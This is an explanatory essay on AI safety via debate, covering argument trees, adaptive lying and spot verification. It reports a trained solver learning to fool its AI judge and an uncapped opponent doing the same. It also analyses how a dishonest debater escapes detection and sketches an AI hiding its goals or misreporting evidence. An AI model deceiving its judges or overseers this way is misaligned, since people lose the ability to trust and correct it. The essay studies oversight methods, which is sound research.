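# Whether a lying AI debater must keep a whole false picture of the world consistent

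## How a debate settles a large question along one path

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors to answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer before a judge who knows less than either, and the judge's verdict is the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can rate a robot's backflip without being able to do one, so human ratings are enough for tasks like that. Ratings stop working when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also have a flaw that needs pointing out. Debate lets this exchange continue until the judge has enough information to decide.

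In the simplest version, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from leaving a bad argument unchallenged. Neither debater is told to lie, and both may give the same answer. When researchers test the method or reason about it, though, they assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer truthfully and a dishonest debater to defend a wrong one.

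Training works by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. One model plays both sides, so the debaters are about equally skilled, and each improvement gives the model a harder opponent. Once training ends, the developers can drop the debate and use only the model's opening answer.

Google DeepMind now does this with language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems while an opponent attacked its solutions before an AI judge. When they trained the solver without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge, so the judge's approval kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the opponent, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under the judge alone and the best accuracy from training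 on the correct answers. The researchers had to cap the length of the opponent's visible critiques because, in early runs, an uncapped opponent also learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed. These debates last only a few turns, so they are better evidence that an adversary helps than that a long chain of argument and counterargument remains reliable.

The proposal rests on the central claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and offered some early support from a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The structure of a debate also gives a reason to hope the claim is true, because a false answer to a large question needs many supporting claims and the opponent has to refute only one of them.

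### The argument tree

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't add anything that would change the judge's mind, the judge chooses Bali.

The debaters left out nearly everything, including jet lag and the price of the flight. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sketches some of the other arguments they could have made. In one, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob answers that the judge prefers heat to cold. Alice then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January.

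The argument tree contains every claim and subclaim that could come up in the debate. A branch is one route down from the top claim, and a leaf is a claim at the bottom that the judge can check directly. The full justification for "Bali" is the whole tree, which is too big to show anyone. The judge sees only one branch, but it is informative because Alice, who wanted Bali to lose, could have raised any objection and chose the passport. If she is a good debater and her best objection failed, the others would presumably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game learns something about which of them is stronger, even without being able to evaluate the moves.

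Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that one debater has a tree in its head and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable searcher comes back with a sound leaf, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound. She added that a transcript supports the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms.

Keeping the debate to one branch requires rules that human debaters would find odd. Under the 2018 proposal, refuting any one of the opponent's points is enough to win. A debater who changes position also loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "wait, no, Hawaii", she would have conceded the point at issue, that Bali beats Alaska.

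The same narrowing works on technical material. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system submitting a large code change and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The submitter defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that a software library called there doesn't behave as the submitter claims. The submitter cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without having read the code. This is a recursive debate, which splits a claim into subclaims, takes up one disputed subclaim and repeats until the judge can decide.

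### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with prime numbers. In a small case, there are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice, the dishonest debater, says there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't count the primes.

Alice must say how many of her seven primes lie in 1–8 and how many in 9–16. If her two counts don't add up to seven, she loses immediately. The true counts are 4 and 2, but suppose she answers 4 and 3. Bob knows the true counts, so he picks 9–16, and Alice must now split her claim of three primes in the same way.

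| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4, 9–16: 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 1, 13–16: 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 13–14: 1, 15–16: 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15: 1, 16: 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four splits, Alice is left defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

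Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else. With an opening split of 5 and 2, Bob would have gone into 1–8 instead. She could even have said 6 and 1, which makes both halves false and gives Bob a choice of targets. What she can't do is make both halves true. Call the error of a count the amount by which it differs from the truth. True counts add up across the two halves of a range, and the rules force Alice's counts to add up as well, so the errors must also add up:

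error(1–16) = error(1–8) + error(9–16)

The left side is 1, so the two terms on the right cannot both be 0, and at least one half contains an error. The same reasoning applies when Alice splits that half, and to each false half after it, until the error is in a single number where the judge can see it. This argument does not depend on primes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, for any question that the parties can break into subquestions with an agreed rule for combining the answers. If every sub-answer were right, the rule would return the right answer to the original question. A debater whose wrong answer passes the combining check must therefore have given at least one wrong sub-answer.

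Alice's task is easy if she is honest. She answers six and splits it into 4 and 2. Whichever half Bob picks is true, both at this split and at every later one.

But Bob has to know which half is false, not just that one of them is. Suppose that on his first move against the false seven he had picked 1–8, where Alice's count of four was correct. She could have told the truth from then on, the judge would have found her last claim sound, and the false total would have stood. Li and colleagues stress that the 2018 theory assumes an opponent who can identify the false half, and that finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than writing the subproblems down.

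With such an opponent, the judge has far less to check than if it tested every number. Doubling the range adds only one split. For the numbers up to 2^20, a little over a million, the debate takes twenty splits, and the judge checks twenty additions and tests one number.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation runs. For every such problem, there is a judge who gets the right answer by watching two perfect players debate. The judge's running time and the number of moves in the debate also grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem places no limit on the debaters' own computing power.

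### Rules for arguments in words

Few disputes split into smaller questions as cleanly as a dispute over a count. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how OpenAI researchers tested debate in late 2019 with people as the debaters. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Free-form argument didn't meet that goal. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered attention back to the most persuasive part of the case. The honest debater often knew where the flaw was but couldn't keep the discussion on it.

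The researchers responded with rules that narrow the debate each round. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each gives two to four supporting subclaims, in no more than 250 characters, and then raises objections to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the debaters drop the rest. This continues until the debate reaches a preset depth or neither debater challenges anything. The judge then decides the last round, using the earlier ones mainly for context, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters first disagree over whether there are nine or eight primes up to 20, then whether there are five or four up to 10, and finally whether there are two or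 one between 5 and 10.

It took some trial and error to settle who should choose the objection. In the prime game the choice is obviously Bob's, but here both sides make arguments and both sides object. The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose, as the harshest test. When the choice was made at random between the two debaters' preferences, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question whenever it won the draw, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano therefore require a debater to give up a small part of the score to pick the next topic. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one is chosen at random.

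The update also has the debaters argue over which of two answers is better, since people can argue forever over whether a sentence like "the King of France is bald" is true or false. Each round now includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything both sides have just said. Without it, a debater who faced a set of true but misleading statements would have nothing to object to. Another rule lets a debater question a saved earlier copy of the opponent.

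The debaters still cover only part of the tree. In the prime debate, Alice stated nine counts: her total and two more at each of four splits. The tree contains 31 ranges, including single numbers. Nobody asked her how many primes there are between 1 and 4, and she never said. In the debate over a million numbers, she would state 41 counts out of roughly two million.

Alice didn't have to plan ahead for the counts she did state, either. In the formal definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, each message can depend on every message before it. Alice could wait to decide where in 9–16 her extra prime was until Bob had picked that range, and if he had picked 1–8 she would never have needed to decide. Li and colleagues note that the tree itself usually forms as the debate proceeds. Irving described a liar who improvises in this way in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through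 Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). A debater falsely claims that quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. The opponent asks for the algorithm. There isn't one, so the liar makes one up on the spot, and the opponent begins to examine it.

Alice lost because of one number out of sixteen. Did she ever need a story about the 22 ranges that nobody asked about?

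## Three ways a lie can be consistent

Alice didn't need a story about the other 22 ranges to make her counts add up at every split, and she lost only because 15 is not a prime. But adding up along a single route is the weakest sense of "consistent", and people who say that a liar has to keep a story straight usually mean something stronger.

Treating a debater as a function helps separate the meanings. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines a debater's strategy as a function that takes the question under debate and all the messages the debater has sent or received so far, and returns a probability for each message the debater could send next. Ignoring the probabilities for now, we can write A(h, q) for the answer Alice gives to question q after history h.

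Path consistency holds if no two answers that Alice gave in one finished debate contradict each other. Her answers were path-consistent throughout, since 7 = 4 + 3, 3 = 1 + 2, 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 = 1 + 0.

Alice has fixed answers if she would answer each question the same way whenever Bob could ask it, in other possible debates as well as the actual one. Formally, A(h, q) = A(h′, q) for every question q and any two histories h and h′ after which Bob could ask q. Her answers then depend only on the question, so A(q) describes her completely.

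Global coherence requires a debater's answers to be fixed, to fit together at every split in the argument tree, and to agree with the judge at every leaf the judge can check. A globally coherent debater is therefore path-consistent on every path. Fixed answers alone don't guarantee path consistency. For example, a debater who says "seven" for every range contradicts itself at the first split, because 7 + 7 is not 7.

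Language models answer partly at random, so Barnes and colleagues use a looser version of fixed answers, in which the model gives one answer to each question more than half the time. An honest debater who knows the facts has fixed answers without trying, since whether 15 is prime doesn't depend on how the debate reached that question. The debate's history can still affect what an honest debater brings up. Holland and colleagues stress that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to make and in what order.

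The three requirements differ greatly in how many counts they constrain. If N is a power of two, the tree for the numbers up to N contains 2N − 1 ranges, and one debate covers 2 log₂N + 1 of them. For N = 16, path consistency constrains the nine counts that Alice states, and global coherence constrains all 31.

In the strict halving game, only one sequence of picks leads to each range. If Alice always responds to the same picks in the same way, her answers are fixed even if she hasn't planned them, so she gains nothing by putting off the decision. That changes if Bob can ask about one number of his choice before the halving starts. If he asks about 15, Alice says it isn't prime and later puts her extra prime at 9, and if he asks about 9, she does the reverse. Neither debate contains a contradiction, but her lying is now adaptive, because her answer about 15 depends on what Bob asked first.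 Adapting doesn't save her here, since Bob can follow the extra prime wherever she puts it. In a debate in ordinary language, the same question can come up by many routes, so a liar has far more room to adapt.

### Changing the secret word

A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues compared adaptive lying to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other narrows it down with questions. The first player can cheat by switching words whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer so far. Suppose the word is "heron" and the guesser has learned that it is a bird that lives near water. When the guesser asks whether it is a heron, the cheat switches to "duck" and says no. As the commenter noted, the cheat doesn't need to have a word in mind at all and can just give whichever answer leaves the most words possible.

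The guesser can't catch this from the answers, because some word fits them all and an honest player who had chosen it would have given the same answers. Computer scientists use such cheats to prove that a problem needs a certain number of questions. *Adversary Arguments* (Erickson, 2009) introduces the technique with three-card monte. The dealer hides the queen before shuffling, so any card the tourist picks is black. The dealer then slips the queen back under one of the other cards and pretends it was there all along. The tourist could prove the cheating only by seeing all the black cards at once.

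Erickson's lecture notes also describe a game in which a cheat needs to remember only two positions in a string of 0s and 1s. The string has an even length, and the guesser looks at one position at a time and must say whether a 0 is ever followed directly by a 1. Everything up to the first remembered position is a 1, everything from the second onwards is a 0, and the positions in between are undecided. When the guesser asks about an undecided position, the cheat replaces one of the two remembered positions with it, choosing the one that leaves an even number undecided. The guesser therefore has to look at the entire string, however long it is, even though the cheat never has a string in mind.

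How much the cheat gains depends on the problem. *Between the deterministic and non-deterministic query complexity* (Gerbner, 2019) compares a player who can't change the secret with one who can change it up to k times and one who can change it freely. The guesser can see the current secret and only has to prove what it is. With 1,024 possible words and yes-or-no questions, the guesser needs one question ("Is it 'heron'?") if the word can't change, four if the player can change it three times, and ten if the player can change it freely. But when the task is to find the largest of n numbers by comparing pairs, the guesser needs n − 1 comparisons in every case, so changing the numbers doesn't help the cheat.

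Adaptive lying is different from evasion, which avoids contradiction by not answering. In one of the OpenAI physics debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater evaded by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of its own. An adaptive liar gives definite answers but chooses them late. A debater who decides in advance to claim that 15 is prime, and does so however the question comes up, is telling a fixed lie rather than an adaptive one.

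The player who changes words also differs from the liar in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991), because that player's answers never contradict each other. The liar may answer falsely up to a set fraction of the time, which the guesser knows, and the false answers can contradict the true ones. The paper shows how large that fraction can be before the guesser loses the ability to win.

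### The burden of invention

A popular argument for debate is that liars lose because the truth is easier to keep track of. *Debate*, a chapter in an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that an honest model can keep its story consistent more easily than a dishonest one, which struggles with the details it has made up. Telling the truth may also take less mental effort, leaving the honest debater more for finding flaws in the other side's case.

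The best-known account of why the details multiply, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is older and isn't about debate. Yudkowsky imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from a certain beach. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and a liar who isn't a geologist can't know which details to fake. In another example, someone falsely claims to have been on a business trip and, when asked what it was about, says it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. The listener is impressed and wants to call the boss to say thank you, so the liar must also claim that the boss is out of the office.

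Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The honest debater can read answers off the world, while the liar has to make them up.
2. Facts are connected, so one false answer forces others.
3. The opponent can ask about any of them.
4. The liar therefore needs a complete and consistent false world.
5. Such a world is harder to produce than a description of the real one, so the liar eventually slips.

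Premise 1 is true of some debaters who defend wrong answers, but not all. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying requires believing that what one says is false. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer has nothing to invent and could argue for it as effectively as an honest opponent argues for the right one. A deliberate liar doesn't have to invent much either. Alice knows the true counts and can use them wherever they don't hurt her case.

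Premise 2 is right that lies spread, but they may not spread far. If Alice's only lie is that 15 is prime, her counts of primes are false only for ranges that contain 15.

| | Numbers up to 16 | Numbers up to 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in the whole tree | 31 | 2,097,151 |
| Counts Alice states in one debate | 9 | 41 |
| Counts that are false if her only lie is about 15 | 5 | 21 |

A lie can be consistent if it changes only one set of connected facts and leaves everything else true, and some lies require changing almost nothing else. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky returns to the pebble example, this time with someone passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble. He reports that a geologist wrote in to say most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would have worked. He also concedes in his original essay that plenty of liars get away with it. One reader went further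 and gave the example of an AI that falsely says rewriting its own goals hasn't led it to want to destroy humanity. The reader saw no way to catch that lie through connected facts until the AI began to act on the goal.

The argument fails for debate at the step from 3 to 4. Bob can ask about any range, but in one debate he asks about only a few. Alice needs an answer to each question when he asks it, which is much easier than having one set of answers that works for every question he might have asked. The argument therefore needs the unstated premise that Bob will ask about everything, or that someone will compare what Alice says on one route with what she would have said on another. Ordinary debate doesn't include such a comparison. Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar objection about everyday life, where most lies survive because nobody checks.

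Premise 5 is also weak, because even a liar who needed fixed answers wouldn't have to store a false world. A rule that produces each answer on demand is enough. For Alice, the rule could be "give the true count, and add one if the range contains 15". With it she could answer all 31 questions, or all two million in the larger game, without writing the counts down, and every sum would come out right.

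The rule can work even for a liar who doesn't know the true counts. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who has only rough estimates for large ranges. Say the true total is 1,000 and the liar claims 1,010. The liar's estimates for the two halves are 480 and 510, which add up to 990, 20 short of the claim. The liar adds 10 to each, and the new figures, 490 and 520, add up to 1,010. When the opponent picks a half, the liar does the same with the figure claimed for that half.

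The argument is partly right, because a liar who has to improvise under pressure may make mistakes, and a weak model may make many. But these mistakes depend on the liar's skill, and training against a strong opponent should reduce them. Those who practise deceiving "tend to get quite good at it", as one verse reply to Yudkowsky puts it.

### When no coherent lie exists

The player who changes words has an advantage over Alice because at least one real word fits every answer, however often the player switches. Alice's claim that there are seven primes up to 16 could not be true under any circumstances.

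Suppose that a debater has an answer for every claim in the tree and that the answers are globally coherent. Suppose also that the judge checks every leaf accurately and that each step is valid, meaning that true answers to the parts always combine into a true answer to the whole. The leaf answers agree with the judge's checks, so they are true. Each claim just above the leaves follows from true answers by a valid step, so it is also true. The same reasoning applies at every level up to the top claim, which must therefore be true.

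A false top claim requires a false leaf or an invalid step. If the leaves settle the question through valid steps, no debater can construct a globally coherent lie, however intelligent or well prepared.

Checking the sums alone doesn't rule out much. Alice can build a complete set of counts that totals seven by picking any seven of the sixteen numbers, calling them prime and counting upwards. There are 11,440 ways to do this, and in each of them all 31 counts fit together. Ten of them keep the six real primes and add one false one. But all 11,440 include at least one number that would fail the judge's test, so having a complete story ready helps Alice only if the judge can be kept from testing the false numbers.

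Suppose instead that the leaves don't settle the question, because the judge can't test any number above 12. Then the false story, in which 15 is prime, and the true story both pass every check the judge can make. Alice can answer every question from the false story, giving the same answers an honest debater would give if it were true. In that case, a dishonest opponent could raise the same objections that Bob raises now. The judge may still find one story less plausible, but has no grounds for that from the debate.

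Irving and colleagues give the simplest case, a debate over whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever reveals the coin. "Heads" and "tails" are both coherent, and arguing won't show which is true. Barnes described a more practical case to Filan. A model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the training data the model had seen. Checking that claim would mean going back through the training data, which nobody can do every time the rule comes up. The evidence exists, but the judge can't get to it, so the model could misreport how well the rule had worked and still tell a story with no visible flaw.

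### Three conditions under which an adapting liar loses

Alice can fail without being caught in a contradiction, and adapting her answers may not help. No matter how she splits a false claim, either her sub-answers don't combine into it or at least one of them is false. Bob can therefore follow a false part at each split until he reaches a leaf that the judge checks.

This argument doesn't depend on what Alice would have said on another route or assume that lying is difficult for her. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a formal model in which both debaters are all-powerful and the judge can make only a limited number of checks. A debate protocol counts as a solution only if the honest debater can force the correct outcome against any dishonest strategy, including adaptive ones. One commenter on the OpenAI write-up asked how much of the work on debate rests on a "reason works"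 story, in which truth reliably has an advantage, and how much on complexity theory. The burden of invention is a version of that story, and the proofs don't use it.

They do rely on three conditions.

Each claim must have one meaning. Suppose nobody has said whether 1 counts as a prime. Alice can reach seven by including it. If Bob narrows the debate to whether 1 is prime, she says that by "prime" she meant a number divisible only by 1 and itself. If he attacks the total instead, she says she meant the usual definition. The step "at least one of them is false" no longer works, because whether a sub-answer is false depends on a definition that Alice can still choose. Honest debaters can also appear to change their answers when a term changes meaning. In a calculation, as another commenter pointed out, x may be 2 at one stage and 4 at the next because someone has squared it.

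To catch the lie, the opponent must be able to tell which part is false. If Alice's only lie is about 15 and Bob picks halves by tossing a coin, he reaches 15 one time in 16. With numbers up to 2^20, he reaches the lie about one time in a million. The liar with the rough estimates exploits this, because an opponent with equally rough estimates can't tell which half is further from the truth. A false argument whose error neither side can find defeats the honest debater in the same way.

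Recent work has made this condition more precise but has not removed it. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, a debater can beat any opponent by splitting every claim honestly and correctly. The earlier prover-estimator protocol guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. A debater who knows the truth may therefore still not know how to respond to a liar who adapts. But Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to find a flawed subclaim with reasonable probability. The bound holds for any protocol that can query human judgments but has no other information about how people reach them. Their own protocol already matches the bound, so searching with fewer queries would require more information about the judgments.

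Even if Bob does everything right, he depends on the judge being able to check the last step. If the judge couldn't have tested whether 15 is prime, the prime debate would have ended with four correct sums and two debaters who disagreed about one number.

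## What the judge's check of a single fact catches

The judge checked what Alice had said against a fact she didn't control only once in the debate, by testing whether 15 is prime. Until then the judge had only compared her counts with one another, and she could choose counts that agreed. Spot verification is the judge's own check of one fact or one step of an argument. A liar can make a new answer fit any earlier answer but can't change what the check will show. However, a debate may contain hundreds of claims, and the judge may have time to check only one.

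### One pixel of a photograph

Irving and colleagues designed a game around this problem. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. If it shows a cat, one debater says so and the other has to argue that it is a dog. They can say whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each can also reveal a single pixel to the judge during the game. The pixel appears in its true colour, so it is the only thing they can't lie about.

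The honest debater draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit to an eye there, and answers that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Revealing the pixel now wouldn't settle the dispute, because both debaters say it is green. The honest debater needs a place where their accounts differ, and replies that if this were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green.

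If the liar says there is green at the top, the honest debater can reveal a pixel there and win. If the liar agrees that there isn't, the liar has to explain why the grass stops so abruptly. The liar might say the dog's paw covers the rest, but then the paw must have a colour and an outline, and the honest debater can ask about those too. With each new excuse, the liar makes claims about more of the picture, and the real picture is unlikely to match them all.

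*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists three kinds of claim that can end this game: one that conflicts with the debater's own answer, one that conflicts with something the debater said earlier, and one specific enough for the judge to check. A skilful adaptive liar can avoid the first two by remembering what has been said, but memory doesn't help when the judge checks the pixel.

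Irving and colleagues played the game informally on a website they had built. They found lying extremely difficult as long as the debaters knew how to play, but they left formal experiments to others. A photograph is also an easy case, because every pixel has a definite colour and both debaters can see all of them.

### Checks that nobody makes

The debaters can reveal only one pixel, but they can describe others in words. Suppose the honest debater states the colours of fifty pixels and reveals none of them. If any colour were wrong, the opponent could reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't do so has in effect admitted that all fifty are right. The judge therefore learns fifty facts without checking any. Irving and colleagues conclude that the real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can follow it.

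This inference holds only if the opponent can see the photograph and expects the judge to act on a false claim. Otherwise, the opponent would stay silent whether the colours were right or wrong. Kovařík and Carey use the same reasoning in their mathematical model of debate, where the judge can check one feature of the world per debate. They leave out lies about features because, they argue, a debater wouldn't tell a lie that the opponent could point out and the judge could test and punish.

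In the hidden coin example from the previous section, the judge has no way to check the answer. If one debater says "heads", the other has nothing to reveal, so the judge learns nothing when the other fails to refute it. Irving and colleagues add that debaters must be unable to fake what they reveal. If they could repaint a pixel of the photograph before showing it, seeing the pixel would not help the judge either.

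### Quotations the judge can trust

In a debate about a text, a quotation that software has matched against the original can serve the same purpose as the pixel. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment to show a benefit from debate on a realistic task, and it used such quotations. The researchers recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates on its debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge hadn't. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and one debater had to defend each.

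A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted the quoted words so that the judge knew they were in the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who had the same access to the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

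With human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 took both roles, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and a single adviser. GPT-4 was a poor liar. As an adviser, it left judges right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its clumsy lies gave away which side it was on. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time.

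A year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit with AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds. Their software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones.

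| Year | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Right with debate | Right with one adviser | Right with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and let the debaters only argue, the AI judges' accuracy fell because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. Accuracy was higher with only quotations than with quotations and arguments together. They warn that without verified evidence, a debater could make up another story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to discover it. Even when unverified quotations were marked, AI judges sometimes believed them despite being told not to.

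The 2023 experiment also gives some support to the idea that a check can have an effect even when nobody uses it. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or just under a thousand characters, while lone human advisers revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser has to back up every claim, while a debate judge can put more trust in a claim that the opponent fails to refute. They didn't test this explanation separately.

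These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the debaters were early AI models that were prompted rather than trained to debate. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment did train its debaters, but it used mathematics problems and didn't test whether a judge with verified quotations can expose an invented story.

### What a caught lie costs

One of the 2023 debates was about *Stalemate in Space*, a story in which a woman named Evelyn infiltrates the household of a telepath named Perat. The question was whether Perat manipulates Evelyn by reading her true thoughts or trusts her because she has fooled him. He trusts her, and after two exchanges the judge gave that answer a 75% probability.

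The debater defending the wrong answer had said that Perat manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father. The debater defending the right answer lied, saying that another woman had shot him while Evelyn watched, and supported this with genuine quotations that mentioned "the woman". The opponent replied that Perat and Evelyn were the only people on the balcony. The judge noted that the debater defending the right answer had given no evidence of another woman there, and ended the debate 99% confident in the wrong answer.

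The software had confirmed that the quoted words were in the story, but it couldn't confirm whom they referred to. When the lie was exposed, it counted against a true answer. A judge who learns that a debater has lied still has to guess what the lie implies about the correct answer.

As Michael and colleagues read the 2018 proposal, the judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. They relaxed this rule in their own experiment and asked judges only how likely each answer was to be right, so a lie was one more piece of evidence. Their debaters could misread a story, and the judge couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. Judges still usually penalized obvious liars heavily.

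A simple calculation shows how the two rules differ. Suppose a debater would win with probability p without the lie and p + g if the lie goes unnoticed, and that the chance of exposure is c. If exposure means immediate defeat, lying pays when

(1 − c)(p + g) > p, which is the same as c < g / (p + g).

If the judge merely weighs the lie, exposure lowers the chance of winning from p to p − d, and lying pays when

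c < g / (g + d).

The penalty d can't be larger than p, so immediate defeat is the harshest penalty. Suppose a debater has an 80% chance of winning and could raise it to 90% with an undetected lie. If exposure means immediate defeat, the lie is worth telling only if the chance of exposure is below 11%. If exposure only lowers the debater's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, the limit rises to 33%.

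A debater who is about to lose has much less to fear from immediate defeat. If the debater has a 2% chance of winning and a successful lie would raise it to 32%, lying improves the debater's odds unless the chance of exposure is above about 94%. The rule therefore deters a debater with a strong case far more than one with a hopeless case. To deter a debater with a hopeless case, the opponent and the judge have to make exposure almost certain, as checking the pixel does.

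The consequences of a contradiction also depend on the rules. If a debater has said two things that can't both be true, the judge knows that at least one is false without looking at the story. If a contradiction means immediate defeat, the debate could end there, so every answer an adaptive liar gives remains a risk until the last turn. If the judge only weighs the contradiction, the liar can withdraw the less useful statement, call it a slip and carry on.

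But honest debaters make mistakes too. In a debate about a story called *Jupiter's Joke*, the debater with the right answer said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage showing that they had been hidden on Mars, and the debater admitted to having read too quickly. The judge overreacted, calling this a flat-out lie and putting 90% on the wrong answer. If debaters lost immediately when caught in a false statement, honest debaters would lose over mistakes like this one. Michael and colleagues expect strict penalties to become more useful as debaters get better and make fewer mistakes.

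Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by refuting one of the opponent's points, but they foresaw that a judge who sees a weak point refuted may still believe a more moving one. They also recognised that some good arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, any of which might be wrong. For these arguments, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

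### How little the judge has to read

A check is useful only if the judge is able to do it. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work as the total number of bits (single 0s and 1s) the judge must read from the question's data and the debate transcript. The judge doesn't have to read the rest of the transcript.

Its main theorem shows that the problems debate can settle in a reasonable number of moves, with a judge who runs in reasonable time, are exactly those where a judge can reach the right verdict by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the data. Doubling the data therefore adds only a constant number of bits. The judge may also need a fixed reference table for each length.

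The paper also gives a more concrete bound. If a computer could answer the question with s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. One debater writes out every step, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to identify that step and three more to see its result and its two inputs. For 2^20 operations, a little over a million, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

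The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has fewer than 2^k places to look across all possible debates. If the correct answer depends on every one of a million bits of data, k has to be about 20. With a smaller k, the judge would never look at some of the data in any debate, and a liar could safely misstate it. Letting the judge choose at random lowers k by at most about three if the judge must be right two times in three.

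These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the false step if there is one. The bits are also much simpler than the things people have to judge. A judge can look up the result of a logical operation without having to interpret it, but a reader of *Stalemate in Space* would still have to decide who "the woman" is. Li and colleagues instead count queries to human judgment, which is closer to how a human judge would spend time. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how such queries would affect its totals, and whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as in theory.

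### Misleading without a false statement

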